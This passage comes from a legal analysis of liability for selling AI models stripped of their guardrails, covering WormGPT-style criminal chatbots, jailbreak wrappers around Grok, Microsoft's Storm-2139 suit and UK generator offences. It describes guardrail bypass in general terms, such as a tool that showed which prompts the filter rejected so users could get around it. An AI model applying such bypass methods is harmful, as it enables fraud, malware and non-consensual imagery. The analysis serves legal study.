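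The opposing view is that the prosecutions researchers feared rarely came. The complaint against the head of Germany's computer security agency led to no charges, and the Constitutional Court soon read section 202c narrowly. On this view, campaigners' repeated warnings of prosecution may have discouraged more research than prosecutors did. But researchers also had reason to worry about section 202a, the ordinary offence of unauthorised access to data. In January 2024 a court in Jülich fined a programmer €3,000 under that section after he found a password in a company's software, used it to enter a database and exposed a serious leak of customer data. A narrow reading of the tool offence did not help him, because he was convicted of the access offence.

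Reformers have therefore concentrated on access. Portugal went furthest, with a December 2025 law that exempts researchers who look for flaws to improve security. They must do no more than necessary, promptly report what they find and seek no profit beyond their normal pay. The exemption does not cover methods such as denial-of-service attacks, phishing or installing malware.

Germany's justice ministry published a draft law in November 2024 that would have protected people who enter a system intending to find and report a flaw. The governing coalition collapsed within days, and the draft lapsed. The next coalition promised in 2025 to give security researchers legal certainty. Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis, said in December 2025 that the government was working on a statutory defence for researchers who find and report flaws, subject to safeguards.

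A legal defence to unauthorised access helps toolmakers only indirectly, by making more of their customers' tests lawful. The defence depends on what each user does with a security flaw, so the developer of a public tool cannot use it to judge in advance whether releasing the tool is legally safe.

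## 2023–2026: The sale of unrestricted AI models and guardrail bypass

In 2023 the maker of WormGPT, an early chatbot for criminals, offered it on HackForums, where Taylor Huddleston had sold NanoCore, as an alternative to ChatGPT that "lets you do all sorts of illegal stuff". He advertised illegal use openly, whereas developers of public security tools worry that a prosecutor will mistake their purpose.

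### WormGPT's changing advertisements

Krebs on Security (2023) traced the HackForums account to Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old programmer from Porto, who talked openly about the project. He said other coders had done most of the work and about 200 customers had paid. Licences cost €500 to €5,000, so sales would have totalled about €100,000 even at the lowest price, but he is the only source for the number of customers. The same account had earlier sold a program that stole data and recorded keystrokes.

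WormGPT launched with the disclaimer "We are not responsible if you use this tool for doing bad ..." At the end of July 2023 its operators announced that they were "uncensored, not blackhat", meaning not criminal. The original advertisement disappeared from the forum. Morais said he had blocked several subjects, including murder, drug trafficking, ransomware and financial crime. Yet in late July someone using the HackForums account was still telling another user that malware written with WormGPT would almost certainly get past most antivirus programs.

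The first advertisement later disappeared, but that would give a court applying the marketing test no reason to ignore it. If the new restrictions worked, they might help Morais defend later sales. They also suggest that he could have restricted the model from the start. In *Grokster*, the court treated the distributors' lack of filters, along with their advertising, as evidence against them.

Morais said WormGPT used GPT-J 6B, a freely available model with six billion parameters, and that it was no different from "any other uncensored AI". One reader of the article wondered how WormGPT had any customers, since people could run free uncensored models on a home computer. Many buyers probably did not know that, or did not want to set one up.

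### What later sellers claim

Later sellers charged much less. GhostGPT, another chatbot without the usual guardrails, cost $50, according to ITPro's *Hackers are using a new AI chatbot to wage cyber attacks*. *Hacking as a Prompt* reports that WormGPT 4, which reused a well-known name, cost $50 a month, and that a rival, KawaiiGPT, was free on the code-sharing site GitHub.

MessiahGPT was cheaper still. *Weaponized AI* (2026), a report on criminal forums by the security firm Trellix, describes an offer of 50 free queries and then plans from $8 a month, payable only in cryptocurrency. The advertisement lists ransomware, phishing kits, fraud guides and explosives among the uses, and includes a table of requests that ChatGPT and other models refuse. The operator says he trained the model from scratch, with no guardrails, on material that included leaked documents and dark web archives. Trellix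 confirmed that the service was running but could not check how he had built it. There is reason to doubt that he trained it from scratch, because training a large model that way is expensive and $8 subscriptions would recover the cost slowly.

Researchers have found that some of these products only wrap another company's model. The seller connects a website to that model and adds a jailbreak, a set of instructions that gets the model past its guardrails. Red Hot Cyber's *"Jailbreak as a Service" is Coming* (2025) reports that the security company Cato Networks examined a tool that a user called Keanu posted on BreachForums in February 2025. The tool was a wrapper around Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* reports that Kriminal, a service with plans costing up to $99 a month, had code showing that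 it relied on Grok, even though it advertises that it is "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API".

*Malla*, an academic study by Lin (2024), identified 14 malicious services advertised on nine underground marketplaces and forums. Their vendors either misused public models or ran uncensored ones. *AI's Criminal Underground Revealed*, a summary of research on this market, reports that the malicious code and phishing material from such services were mostly not very effective. One service still took in more than $28,000 in two months.

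A wrapper stops working if the company behind the model closes the seller's account. According to its seller, APEX AI runs on buyers' own machines, which would avoid this weakness. The seller claims that a buyer can enter a target's web address and get a plan for a complete ransomware attack, and also advertises a mode for authorised security testing. Trellix could not verify that the tool consistently works as advertised. A possibly related seller warns customers that a similar product, priced at $100 a month, is "a tool, not a wizard", but welcomes its use for hacking and card fraud.

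Several people who tried to buy FraudGPT lost their money to its seller, according to Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models*. Rapid7 (2026) found that many products in this market were short-lived, deceptive or rebranded, although the demand was real. A seller who takes payment and delivers nothing has defrauded his customers but has not supplied a hacking tool. If the product works, however, even an exaggerated advertisement is good evidence of what the seller wanted customers to do with it.

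### Stolen accounts and free models

Other sellers offer access to the large developers' own models. Trellix found a forum user with an automated system for buying hijacked login sessions for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. He paid between 50 cents for a basic account with little of its allowance left and $35 for a top-tier account with plenty left. Trellix thinks thieves almost certainly obtained the sessions through methods such as phishing and data-stealing malware.

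Another seller passes customers' requests on to the developers' models at what he says is 65 per cent below the official price. He advertises that he adds no filters of his own, but the models' own guardrails still apply. The customer gets a discount and some anonymity, since the developer sees a request from somebody else's account.

People with the right skills can also remove the guardrails from an open-weight model and publish the result. *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime* (Luu and Samuel, 2025) lists uncensored models, and fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, among the things that make cybercrime easier to start. When someone gives such a model away, prosecutors have no customers to question and no sales messages to read. Often the only advertising is the word "uncensored", which also appeals to people with lawful uses.

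There seems to be much less public evidence about people who remove guardrails at a customer's request. This is unsurprising, because such a deal can consist of a private message, a payment and a file, while a subscription service has to advertise to strangers. Prices and customer numbers for the chatbots are therefore a poor guide to the size of this trade.

The advertisements appear on criminal forums and in Telegram channels, but the products are often on ordinary websites. Lin found that some vendors hosted their services on other companies' AI application platforms, and KawaiiGPT was on GitHub. These companies can close a service, as registrars can with a booter, but they can't recall a model people have already downloaded.

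### The suit against Storm-2139

Microsoft has sued a network, which it calls Storm-2139, for selling a way to bypass the guardrails of the Azure OpenAI Service. The service lets paying customers use OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL-E, on Microsoft's computers. Customers' programs usually identify the customer with an API key, a string of 52 random characters that works like a password. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), Microsoft discovered in late July 2024 that somebody was using customers' keys to make prohibited images, and concluded that the keys were stolen. The victims included companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

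The network used two programs. The first, de3u, gave users a simple interface for DALL-E, where they typed a description of an image. The second, a proxy, forwarded the request to Microsoft using a customer's stolen key and sent the picture back. Microsoft's computers treated the request as the customer's own, and the customer paid for it. Microsoft says the group also designed de3u to stop the service from rewriting users' descriptions and to show which ones the content filter had rejected. This helped the group work out how to get around the filter.

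In Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, the company divides the network into creators, who wrote the tools, providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels, and users, who made the images. Many of the images were sexual pictures of celebrities who had not consented. Microsoft named four people:

- Arian Yadegarnia, known as "Fiz", of Iran;
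- Alan Krysiak, known as "Drago", of the United Kingdom;
- Ricky Yuen, known as "cg-dot", of Hong Kong;
- Phát Phùng Tấn, known as "Asakuri", of Vietnam.

Microsoft's diagram of the network shows Yuen as a creator and the other three as providers, but according to the complaint, Yadegarnia, one of the providers, controlled the repository with de3u's source code. Microsoft also identified people in Illinois and Florida but did not name them, to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its claims against the person in Illinois, who had access to the proxy software, but kept the right to sue again.

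Three of the users Microsoft sued had apparently made no images that broke its rules. Microsoft could still sue them because its case rests mainly on the stolen access. Most of the complaint's seven claims would fail against someone who had lawfully downloaded an open-weight model and removed its guardrails.

| Claim | Main facts Microsoft offered | If the seller lawfully downloaded the model |
|---|---|---|
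| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | The defendants entered Microsoft's computers with stolen keys and caused losses of at least $5,000 in a year | Fails, because the model runs on the seller's or buyer's own computer |
| Section 1201: breaking a digital lock | They used stolen keys and got around the content filter | No key to steal, so only an argument about guardrails is left |
| Section 1201: supplying lock-breaking tools | Five of them made or supplied tools and services designed mainly to get past Microsoft's access controls | Again depends on whether a guardrail is a lock |
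| Trade mark law (Lanham Act) | Images carried hidden data that named Microsoft as their source | Fails unless the seller misuses the developer's name |
| Racketeering law (RICO) | The group committed a series of frauds with stolen keys, and sold access with detailed instructions | Fails unless there is some other fraud |
| Trespass to chattels (interfering with another's property) | They used and burdened Microsoft's computers without permission | Fails, because the seller uses nobody else's computers |
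| Interference with contracts | They used up services that Microsoft's customers had paid for | Fails on these facts, though the developer might sue for breach of the model's licence |

Microsoft's claim about supplying tools is the one closest to a hacking tool law. Microsoft says Yuen adapted the proxy for Google's service, using what appear to be stolen Google keys. It did not accuse him of entering its own computers, but he is a defendant to the supply and racketeering claims because neither requires that he used a stolen Microsoft key.

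A seller like the one behind Kriminal is in a legal position between Storm-2139 and someone who downloads a model. If he pays for an account with the developer and resells access through a jailbreak, he breaks the developer's terms but steals no key. The developer can close his account, but unauthorised access to its computers would be harder to prove than against someone using a stolen key.

### The outcome so far

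Microsoft filed the suit under seal in December 2024, and the court made it public the next month, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*. By then the federal court in Virginia had let Microsoft seize a website the network depended on. Some members of the network responded by blaming each other in emails to Microsoft's lawyers, and others posted the lawyers' personal details online. In February 2025 Microsoft named the four defendants and said it was preparing to refer the matter to police and prosecutors in the United States and abroad.

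No final judgment or arrest appears to have become public since. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a history of its cases that runs to June 2026, ends its account of this one with the seizure. The history mentions convictions where there are any, and notes, for example, that an Egyptian court sentenced sellers of a phishing kit to two to three years in prison in February 2026, about 15 months after Microsoft moved to seize their domains.

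The suit disrupted the business but has not yet set a precedent on who is liable. Microsoft asked for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 violations under its section 1201 claims, or between $500,000 and $6.25 million per claim. Even if Microsoft wins, it could have difficulty collecting from defendants in Iran or Vietnam.

### Whether a guardrail is a lock

Section 1201 protects a digital lock if getting past it to reach a work requires the copyright owner's authority. Microsoft's key system fits this fairly well, because Microsoft wrote the software that runs the service and nobody is supposed to use it without a valid key. A defendant could reply that entering a stolen but genuine key opens the lock in the ordinary way and doesn't break it. Microsoft would answer that the group's software also manipulated other parts of the requests.

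Microsoft makes a bolder claim in a single sentence of the complaint, that the defendants reached otherwise closed parts of its software by getting around the content filter. The claim has some merit. The filter checks a prompt and can return an error instead of an image, so a user whose prompt fails cannot use the image generator for that request. Microsoft also gives full control of the filters only to customers it has approved, which makes the filter look more like a lock that opens only with Microsoft's permission.

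But after the filter blocks a request, a customer with a valid key can still use the same generator to make other pictures. The filter only limits what he may do with software he is already allowed to use. It also doesn't block access to an existing work, since the forbidden picture doesn't exist until the model makes it. These objections seem stronger than Microsoft's argument. A judge could also decide in Microsoft's favour on the stolen keys alone, without ruling on the filter.

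Section 1201 separately bans tools for defeating measures that protect a copyright owner's rights, such as limits on copying. A filter that blocks sexual images of celebrities protects their dignity, which is not a right under copyright law. A filter that stops a model from reproducing somebody's song lyrics or source code would more likely count as such a measure. Microsoft offers optional filters that detect known text and code.

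The argument is weaker still for an open-weight model. Someone who downloads it has all its parameters in readable form and can run it without unlocking anything. Those parameters produce both the refusals that the developer trained into the model and the abilities they block, which weakens any claim that the abilities are a locked part of the work. The developer would also have to show that copyright covers the parameters, which is uncertain because a training process set their values. Section 1201 would fit much better if the developer had encrypted the model and the seller had broken the encryption, but a model released that way would not be open-weight.

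### Prosecutions in China

The clearest convictions of people who sold access to a model without its guardrails come from China, where the crime was producing obscene material. Alien Chat was a companion app built on a foreign company's model. *Calls grow to curb obscene content generated by AI* (Cao, 2026) reports that in September 2025 a Shanghai court sentenced the app's developer to four years in prison and its operator to 18 months.

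The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026) reports that the app had 116,000 registered users, of whom 24,000 paid. The court relied on a sample of 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and found obscene material in 3,618 of the chats, or 29 per cent. It also found that the defendants had written and modified instructions to get around the model's "ethical constraints". One defendant, Wang, pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer said he had not meant to develop a pornographic chatbot.

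The percentage is lower than in the Winny case, where an estimated 40 per cent of files were infringing and the developer, Isamu Kaneko, was acquitted. But Kaneko had told his users not to exchange illegal files, while the app's makers, according to the Shanghai court, had worked to remove the model's limits. *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (Zhang, 2026) reports that an appeal court adjourned the case in January 2026 to get expert opinions on technical issues. The appeal was still pending in April. It could matter a good deal how much of the obscene content resulted from the defendants' instructions and how much from what users typed.

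Two other Chinese cases are known mainly from brief AI-generated summaries in a database of AI incidents. OECD's *AI Systems Used for Large-Scale Production and Distribution of Obscene Content* (2026) mentions convictions of people who sold AI tools and tutorials for making pornography. These come closest to convictions for selling a tool, but the summary does not give the charges or the evidence. OECD's *Chinese Court Sentences Six for Using Jailbroken AI to Produce and Sell* (2026) describes a Zhejiang case against six people, led by a former game programmer named Zheng. They were sentenced after modifying a model to bypass its safety controls and using it to make hundreds of thousands of obscene images. Their crime was producing and distributing the content, so the court did not need a separate offence of removing guardrails.

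### No known case against a hacking chatbot's seller

There appear to be no public reports, up to December 2026, of anyone being arrested, charged or convicted for selling a hacking chatbot such as WormGPT or MessiahGPT. The nearest case is RaccoonO365, a phishing service whose operators had added an AI-powered product. According to Microsoft, police made arrests in Nigeria linked to the service in December 2025. But its phishing kits had already helped criminals steal at least 5,000 sets of login details, so selling the AI product alone might not have led to arrests.

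Sellers who use false names and take cryptocurrency are hard to find, but that can't explain the case of WormGPT, whose developer gave interviews. The Chinese prosecutors had an advantage because the models' output was itself illegal. A phishing email or malware on a customer's screen has not yet harmed anyone, so a prosecutor elsewhere would need either a customer's later crime or a hacking tool offence that covers chatbots.

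## 2025–2026: The first offences aimed at suppliers of AI generators

Britain has made it a crime to supply AI tools for making certain sexual images, whether or not a customer makes one. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026, adds two such offences to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. Section 66I covers tools for making fake nude pictures of adults, often called nudification tools, and section 46A covers tools for making child sexual abuse images. Neither offence applies to a chatbot that writes malware or phishing emails.

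The offence on abuse images targets people who sell fine-tuned models. A government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), explains that offenders take ordinary image models, train them further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and sell them to other offenders for large profits. It was already illegal to make, possess or share the images, but not the models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse images, found a web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

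### Section 66I: the reasonable person's view

A person commits this offence by making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a "thing" for use as a generator of purported intimate images. Purported intimate images are fakes that look like photographs or films of an adult who is nude or in another intimate state. A "thing" can be a program, electronic data or a service, so the offence covers websites and bots as well as downloadable models.

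Under subsection (3), the test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant made or supplied the thing for that use. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, by contrast, requires proof that the seller intended criminal use or believed it likely. A man who sincerely regards his app as an art tool can be guilty under section 66I if a reasonable person would conclude from its name, sample pictures and price list that he made or supplied it for the prohibited use.

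Germany's Constitutional Court also looks at advertising and other outward signs when it decides what a hacking program is for, but it treats them as evidence of the developer's intention. Under section 66I, the outward signs alone can be enough, so prosecutors don't have to search for chat logs as they did in the case against Taylor Huddleston, the seller of NanoCore. But a jury may convict a seller who simply misjudged how his product would look to others.

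The tool's main purpose does not matter either. Baroness Levitt, the justice minister who presented the clause in the House of Lords, said it applies "irrespective of whether that is a primary purpose", according to Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes debates. A photo editor with thirty ordinary functions and one that digitally undresses people is therefore covered, although it might not be covered by a law limited to tools designed "primarily" for crime.

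A general image model is a harder case because it may be able to make fake nudes without being supplied for that use. A jury might well convict someone who calls a model "uncensored" and advertises it with nude samples, but acquit someone who posts the same model with a plain technical description.

Hanson and Levitt (2026) confirm in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the basic offence covers generators even if people use them for consensual images. It therefore covers an app that adults use only to make nude pictures of themselves, and the app's maker has to rely on a defence.

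For that defence, he must prove that he took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool to make images of anyone without consent. The Act does not list the steps. The operator of a website could check that the face in each photograph belongs to the customer and refuse pictures of anyone else. Someone who publishes a downloadable model can do much less after its release, and users may remove whatever guardrails he built in. Because the Act requires "all" reasonable steps, a prosecutor can defeat the defence by pointing to one that the supplier left out. The defence would be especially hard to prove for a seller whose business is removing guardrails.

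This is a reverse burden, so a supplier who took precautions but cannot prove they were adequate is guilty. Defence lawyers could ask the courts to require only some evidence of reasonable steps, as English courts have sometimes done with other reverse burdens to protect the presumption of innocence.

Levitt told the Lords that the law very rarely criminalises accidental acts. That is hard to reconcile with subsection (3), which does not mention what the defendant knew or intended. A court might still require some guilty state of mind, since English judges presume that Parliament intends one unless the statute clearly excludes it.

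Separate defences protect the intelligence agencies, people working with the communications regulator Ofcom, and anyone who acts to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A researcher who builds a generator to train software that detects fakes could try to use the crime prevention defence, but would have to prove that this was the purpose.

### Section 46A: makers, suppliers and possessors

The offence on child abuse images has no reasonable person test. It applies to anyone who makes or adapts a thing for use in creating such images, and to anyone who possesses, supplies or offers to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. A customer who keeps such a model therefore commits an offence too.

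Section 66I does not cover possession. Levitt explained that people usually reach nudification tools through a website, a model or a chatbot. A ban on possession might have applied to someone who downloaded a tool's code but not to someone who used the same tool online.

Baroness Kidron, who had proposed a broader offence, complained that section 46A covers only files "deliberately and exclusively created" for making abuse images, but the section contains neither adverb and is wider than that. According to the government's factsheet, the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and targets people who optimise models for abuse. The section does not state those limits either. They depend on its requirement that someone made or adapted the thing to create abuse images, which should exclude a general model that an offender merely misuses.

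A possessor or supplier has a defence if he proves that he did not know, and had no cause to suspect, that the thing was such a generator. Suppose a trader collects 300 add-on files for an image model from various forums and sells them as a bundle, unaware that one was trained to make abuse images. He has a defence if the file's name gave no hint of its purpose, but he is guilty if the name did hint at it and he never looked at the list. Section 3A, by contrast, would not apply to a trader who was merely careless about a hacking tool.

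Makers cannot use this defence, probably because it would add little. The prosecution must already prove that the maker made or adapted the thing to create abuse images, and someone who does not know what he is building can hardly be building it for that purpose. A supplier, however, can be guilty because of someone else's purpose, so he needs a way to show that he was unaware of it.

The rule could matter to a developer who fine-tunes a model for adult pornography on pictures he has not checked, some of which show children. He could argue that he did not adapt the model to make abuse images. If the jury rejected that argument, he could not use ignorance as a separate defence to the charge of making the model, though he could still use it against a charge of supplying the model.

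Section 66I has been in force since 29 June 2026. The offence on child abuse images, section 46A, was not yet in force on 28 July, when the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked the section that creates it, section 72, as "prospective". *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), a summary by the law firm Kingsley Napley, incorrectly gives 29 June as the start date for the whole Act.

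| | Section 66I: intimate images of adults | Section 46A: child sexual abuse images |
|---|---|---|
| Acts covered | Making, adapting, supplying, offering to supply | The same, and possessing |
| What decides the tool's purpose | A reasonable person's view of the circumstances | Whether someone made or adapted it for that use |
| Main defence, which the defendant must prove | Took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent | Did not know or have cause to suspect what it was; not open to makers |
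| Maximum sentence | 3 years | 5 years |
| Where it applies | England and Wales | England and Wales, with parallel offences for Scotland and Northern Ireland |
| Status | In force since 29 June 2026 | Not in force on 28 July 2026 |

### Sellers abroad, company officers and hosts

British nationals and companies can commit either offence abroad. Baroness Bertin, whose proposal had prompted the ban on nudification tools, objected that the ban would not cover foreign apps. Levitt conceded that criminal offences typically apply only where prosecutors can establish British jurisdiction. She expected regulation to reach further, because the Online Safety Act requires social media and search services to have systems for removing content that offers nudification tools. The closure of HackForums' booter section similarly removed a place where sellers advertised their services.

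If a company commits either offence with the consent or connivance of a director or manager, that person is guilty too. According to Kingsley Napley, section 250 of the Act also makes a company liable for any crime that a senior manager commits while acting within his or her authority.

An online service that stores users' files commits neither offence if it did not know a file was a generator when the user provided it and promptly removes the file or blocks access once it knows. This should protect platforms such as Hugging Face, which could not examine every model people upload. The rule makes a host's liability depend partly on what it knew, which the US Supreme Court declined to do in *Cox*. A host that ignores a clear report loses the exemption, although the prosecution must still prove the rest of the offence. The exemption is unlikely to help a website that runs the generator itself,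 since the site does more than store a file.

No charge under section 66I appears to have become public by early December 2026. The offence is only five months old, and police received the Home Office's guidance on it, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), on 15 October. The guidance is non-statutory, so a court would decide a case on the words of the Act.

### The dispute over general-purpose models

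In early 2026 public anger focused on Grok, a mainstream chatbot that people had used to make sexual images of women and children. Kidron cited an estimate that at least 23,000 of its images featured children. She argued that the section 46A offence was too narrow to cover most companies whose services could make such images.

Her Amendment 209, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day)* (2026), would have required every online service, including language models, to assess the risk that people would use it to make child abuse images. A provider that found a risk would have had two working days to report it and 14 days to agree on steps to reduce it. The National Crime Agency could have fined providers outside the Online Safety Act up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

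Kidron wanted to require this testing because the bill only allowed it. A company that tries to make its model produce abuse images in order to find weaknesses could otherwise commit a crime, so the government created a defence for testers whom ministers authorise, but no company has to use it. Lord Clement-Jones supported her, complaining in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) that the bill "remains silent on general-purpose models" that people can easily jailbreak. Lord Pannick, a leading barrister, added that a legal duty to assess the risk would help parents who sued a provider for damages.

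Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, replied that the amendment would duplicate the Online Safety Act and create legal uncertainty. He also thought police resources were better spent on arresting offenders and protecting children. The government proposed to bring more chatbots under the Online Safety Act instead, but Kidron said officials had told her that this would not cover other generative models. Lord Davies, for the Conservatives, asked who would judge whether a company's assessment of its own product was good enough. On 2 March 2026 the Lords rejected the amendment by 145 votes to 121.

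Davies's objection was fair, because the amendment set no standard for a good assessment. But Kidron had identified a limit of supply offences. A prosecutor must show that someone made or supplied a tool for a forbidden use, and the developer of a general model can usually point to many other uses. A duty to test and repair a model applies whatever the model's purpose. The Ministry of Justice's *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026), published on 2 December, lists "closing loopholes on unregulated chatbots" among the steps the government has already taken.

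A company that adds a nudification feature to a general image model can be guilty under section 66I unless it proves it took all reasonable steps. If the same model also makes abuse images of children, the company, somewhat oddly, commits the more serious offence only if somebody made or adapted the model for that use.

### Users, suppliers and regulators elsewhere

Most governments have started with the people who make or share sexual deepfakes. In *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, Bailie (2026) finds that many countries punish sharing them and a smaller but growing number punish making them. South Korea has one of the most comprehensive laws, under which even watching such material can lead to three years in prison.

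Australia's federal offence covers people who transmit sexual deepfakes knowing that the person shown does not consent, or reckless as to whether they do. The maximum sentence is six years, or seven if the offender also made or altered the material. IBTimes UK's *Australian Man Who Made Deepfake Porn of Teenage Girl Avoids Jail* (2026) reports the first sentence under the law, in October 2026. The defendant had made and distributed the images himself, so the case did not concern the supply of a tool. Australia has dealt with suppliers mainly through its online safety regulator. In 2025 the regulator warned a UK-based company about its nudification services, and the company withdrew them from Australia.

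California's AB 621, a civil law that took effect in January 2026, lets victims sue anyone who "knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids or abets" the making or sharing of sexual deepfakes without consent. Recklessness is easier to prove than the intention that American criminal law requires of an accomplice. The law also applies to companies that keep a deepfake pornography service running, for example by hosting it. If a company keeps doing so for 30 days after receiving evidence of violations, a court will presume that it is liable.

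The European Union chose product regulation. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to add nudification tools to the practices banned by the AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, with compliance required by 2 December 2026. The ban covers systems meant for nudification and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against it. The second part resembles the British "reasonable steps" defence, but regulators would enforce it with fines and would not have to prove a criminal state of mind.

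### A German study of providers' liability

Where no specific offence covers suppliers, prosecutors can still try to charge a model's supplier as an accomplice when a user makes illegal material with it. Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026), in *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, examined how this would work in Germany. Two Bavarian cybercrime prosecutors and two legal scholars separately analysed a hypothetical case in which a user downloads a general image model and makes child abuse images with it. They then varied the facts, for example by adding fine-tuning or moving the model to a website, and resolved their disagreements.

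They concluded that the user is the main offender, but that the person responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding and abetting. Conditional intent is enough for this. German criminal law does not punish companies, so the defendant would be an individual, such as a researcher, an independent developer or a company's legal representative.

If one person develops a model and another modifies it, liability shifts mainly to the last person to modify it. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues reason that the original developer's liability is harder to establish because the developer is further removed from the user's crime. The developer could still be liable, since a court would examine what each person contributed. Anyone who sells a fine-tuned model therefore cannot rely on the original developer being held liable instead.

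Guardrails are evidence of what risk the provider accepted. A provider who used state-of-the-art safeguards and reduced the risk to a tolerable level is unlikely to be convicted, but if he used none, or outdated ones, a court may infer that he consciously accepted the risk. The safeguards have to be up to date when the user gets access to the model. For a hosted model, that is at every request. For a downloadable one, it is at the time of download, which could be years after publication. A researcher who left a well-protected model in a permanent archive in 2024 could therefore face liability if someone downloads it in 2026. That seems harsh, since he may be unable to change or remove the file.

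A ban on abuse images in the provider's terms does not protect him from criminal liability. It can even help the prosecution by showing that he foresaw the risk, though, like a disclaimer on a hacking tool, it is weak evidence of anything more. It is more useful to a prosecutor if the provider says the tool is for generating nudity, and if he says it is for generating child abuse images, his intent is plain.

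Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also suggest that technically experienced developers can hardly claim to trust that nobody will misuse their models. If courts accepted this without further evidence, conditional intent would cover almost every competent developer who publishes an image model. Germany's Constitutional Court was more careful in its decision on hacking tools and asked for concrete facts in each case.

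The study is still a useful sign of how a prosecutor might argue, since two of the people who wrote it are prosecutors. No court has tested its conclusions, and the researchers knew of no pending case against a provider. They recall that in 1998 a Munich court gave the German head of the internet provider CompuServe a suspended two-year sentence because customers had reached child abuse images through the service. A higher court overturned the conviction the following year.

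### Export licences for models

Governments can also control who receives a model, as they do with intrusion software. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats this as part of a de facto licensing system, although the president's executive order on access to new models disclaims any licensing requirement. In October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases. Both governments' measures target foreign access to advanced technology, so they would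 do little about someone who downloads a public model, removes its guardrails and sells it to a customer in the same country.

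## How the tests would apply to five kinds of model seller

Nobody appears to have faced charges for selling a hacking chatbot, so no case shows how the older tests would work on model sellers. Five invented sellers can stand in for one:

- (A) The forum seller charges $60 a month for a chatbot. He advertises it on a crime forum as a way to write ransomware, and he answers customers' questions there.
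- (B) The hobbyist takes an open-weight language model, removes its refusals and posts the result for anyone to download free. The description names the method, gives some test scores and calls the model "uncensored".
- (C) The testing firm sells a model that breaks into networks to find their weaknesses. It checks who each client is and which systems the client owns.
- (D) The removal service takes $200 and a customer's model, and returns the model without guardrails. The owner never asks what it is for.
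- (E) The image seller trains an image model on nude photographs and sells copies to "artists and photographers". Some buyers use it to undress pictures of people they know.

The table assumes that a court has jurisdiction over each seller, and that no customer of B, C, D or E has told the seller about a planned crime. The inducement rule comes from *Grokster*, a civil copyright case, so the inducement column only shows how a similar marketing test would work if a legislature wrote one for models.

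| Seller | German purpose test (section 202c) | British belief offence (section 3A) | American aiding and abetting | Inducement by marketing | British section 66I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Forum seller | Guilty | Guilty, unless a hosted chatbot is not an "article" | Guilty if a customer commits a crime he meant to help | Liable | Does not apply to text |
| B. Hobbyist | Probably not guilty | Unclear, because of the word "likely" | Not guilty | Probably not liable | Applies only if the model makes images |
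| C. Testing firm | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not liable | Does not apply |
| D. Removal service | Probably not guilty | Unclear, and may depend on where the work is done | Probably not guilty | Depends on the advertisement | Possible if the customer's model makes images |
| E. Image seller | Does not apply | Does not apply | Not guilty unless he meant to help a buyer's crime | Depends on the advertisement | Guilty if a reasonable person thinks he sells it for fake nudes and he cannot prove the defence |

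### The forum seller and the testing firm

Germany's constitutional court requires outward signs of a developer's criminal intention, and an advertisement for ransomware is a very clear sign. The forum seller's replies to customers are also the kind of evidence that American prosecutors had against Taylor Huddleston, who sold NanoCore.

He has a respectable technical argument that he never hands over a program, because customers type into a website while the model stays on his server. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* avoids this problem for fake nudes by defining a "thing" to include a service. The older definition of an "article" for section 3A mentions programs and data, but not services. A prosecutor could answer that malware is data, and that the seller supplies it whenever the chatbot writes some.

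In the United States, the prosecutor would have to show that a customer committed or attempted a crime. If she could not connect the seller to a particular crime, she would have to meet the higher standard in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), which requires that help with a whole category of crime be "pervasive, systemic, and culpable". A seller who coaches criminals every day might meet that standard.

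The testing firm's business is more ordinary. Amazon began selling an automated penetration-testing service in March 2026, according to Happe and colleagues. The testing firm built its model for attacks that the network's owner has authorised, so the model has no criminal purpose, and the firm has no reason to think any particular client is a criminal.

The testing firm's position changes if it learns that a client has attacked a stranger's network and renews the client's subscription anyway. In England, the firm could then be supplying the model in the belief that misuse is likely. In the United States, the renewal might still be lawful. Mexico's main complaint was that gun makers kept supplying dealers they knew were breaking the law, and the U.S. Supreme Court thought it "far from clear" that this alone could ever amount to aiding and abetting. The makers had sold to those dealers on the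 same terms as everyone else, whereas the drug company in *Direct Sales* had pressed a doctor to buy more. An American testing firm that renews on its usual terms therefore has a defence, but it would probably lose that defence if it offered the client a discount for attacking more targets.

### The hobbyist and the word "likely"

Suppose that each person who downloads the hobbyist's model has an independent 3 per cent chance of using it for a computer crime. The chance that at least one of *n* people does so is:

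1 − 0.97ⁿ

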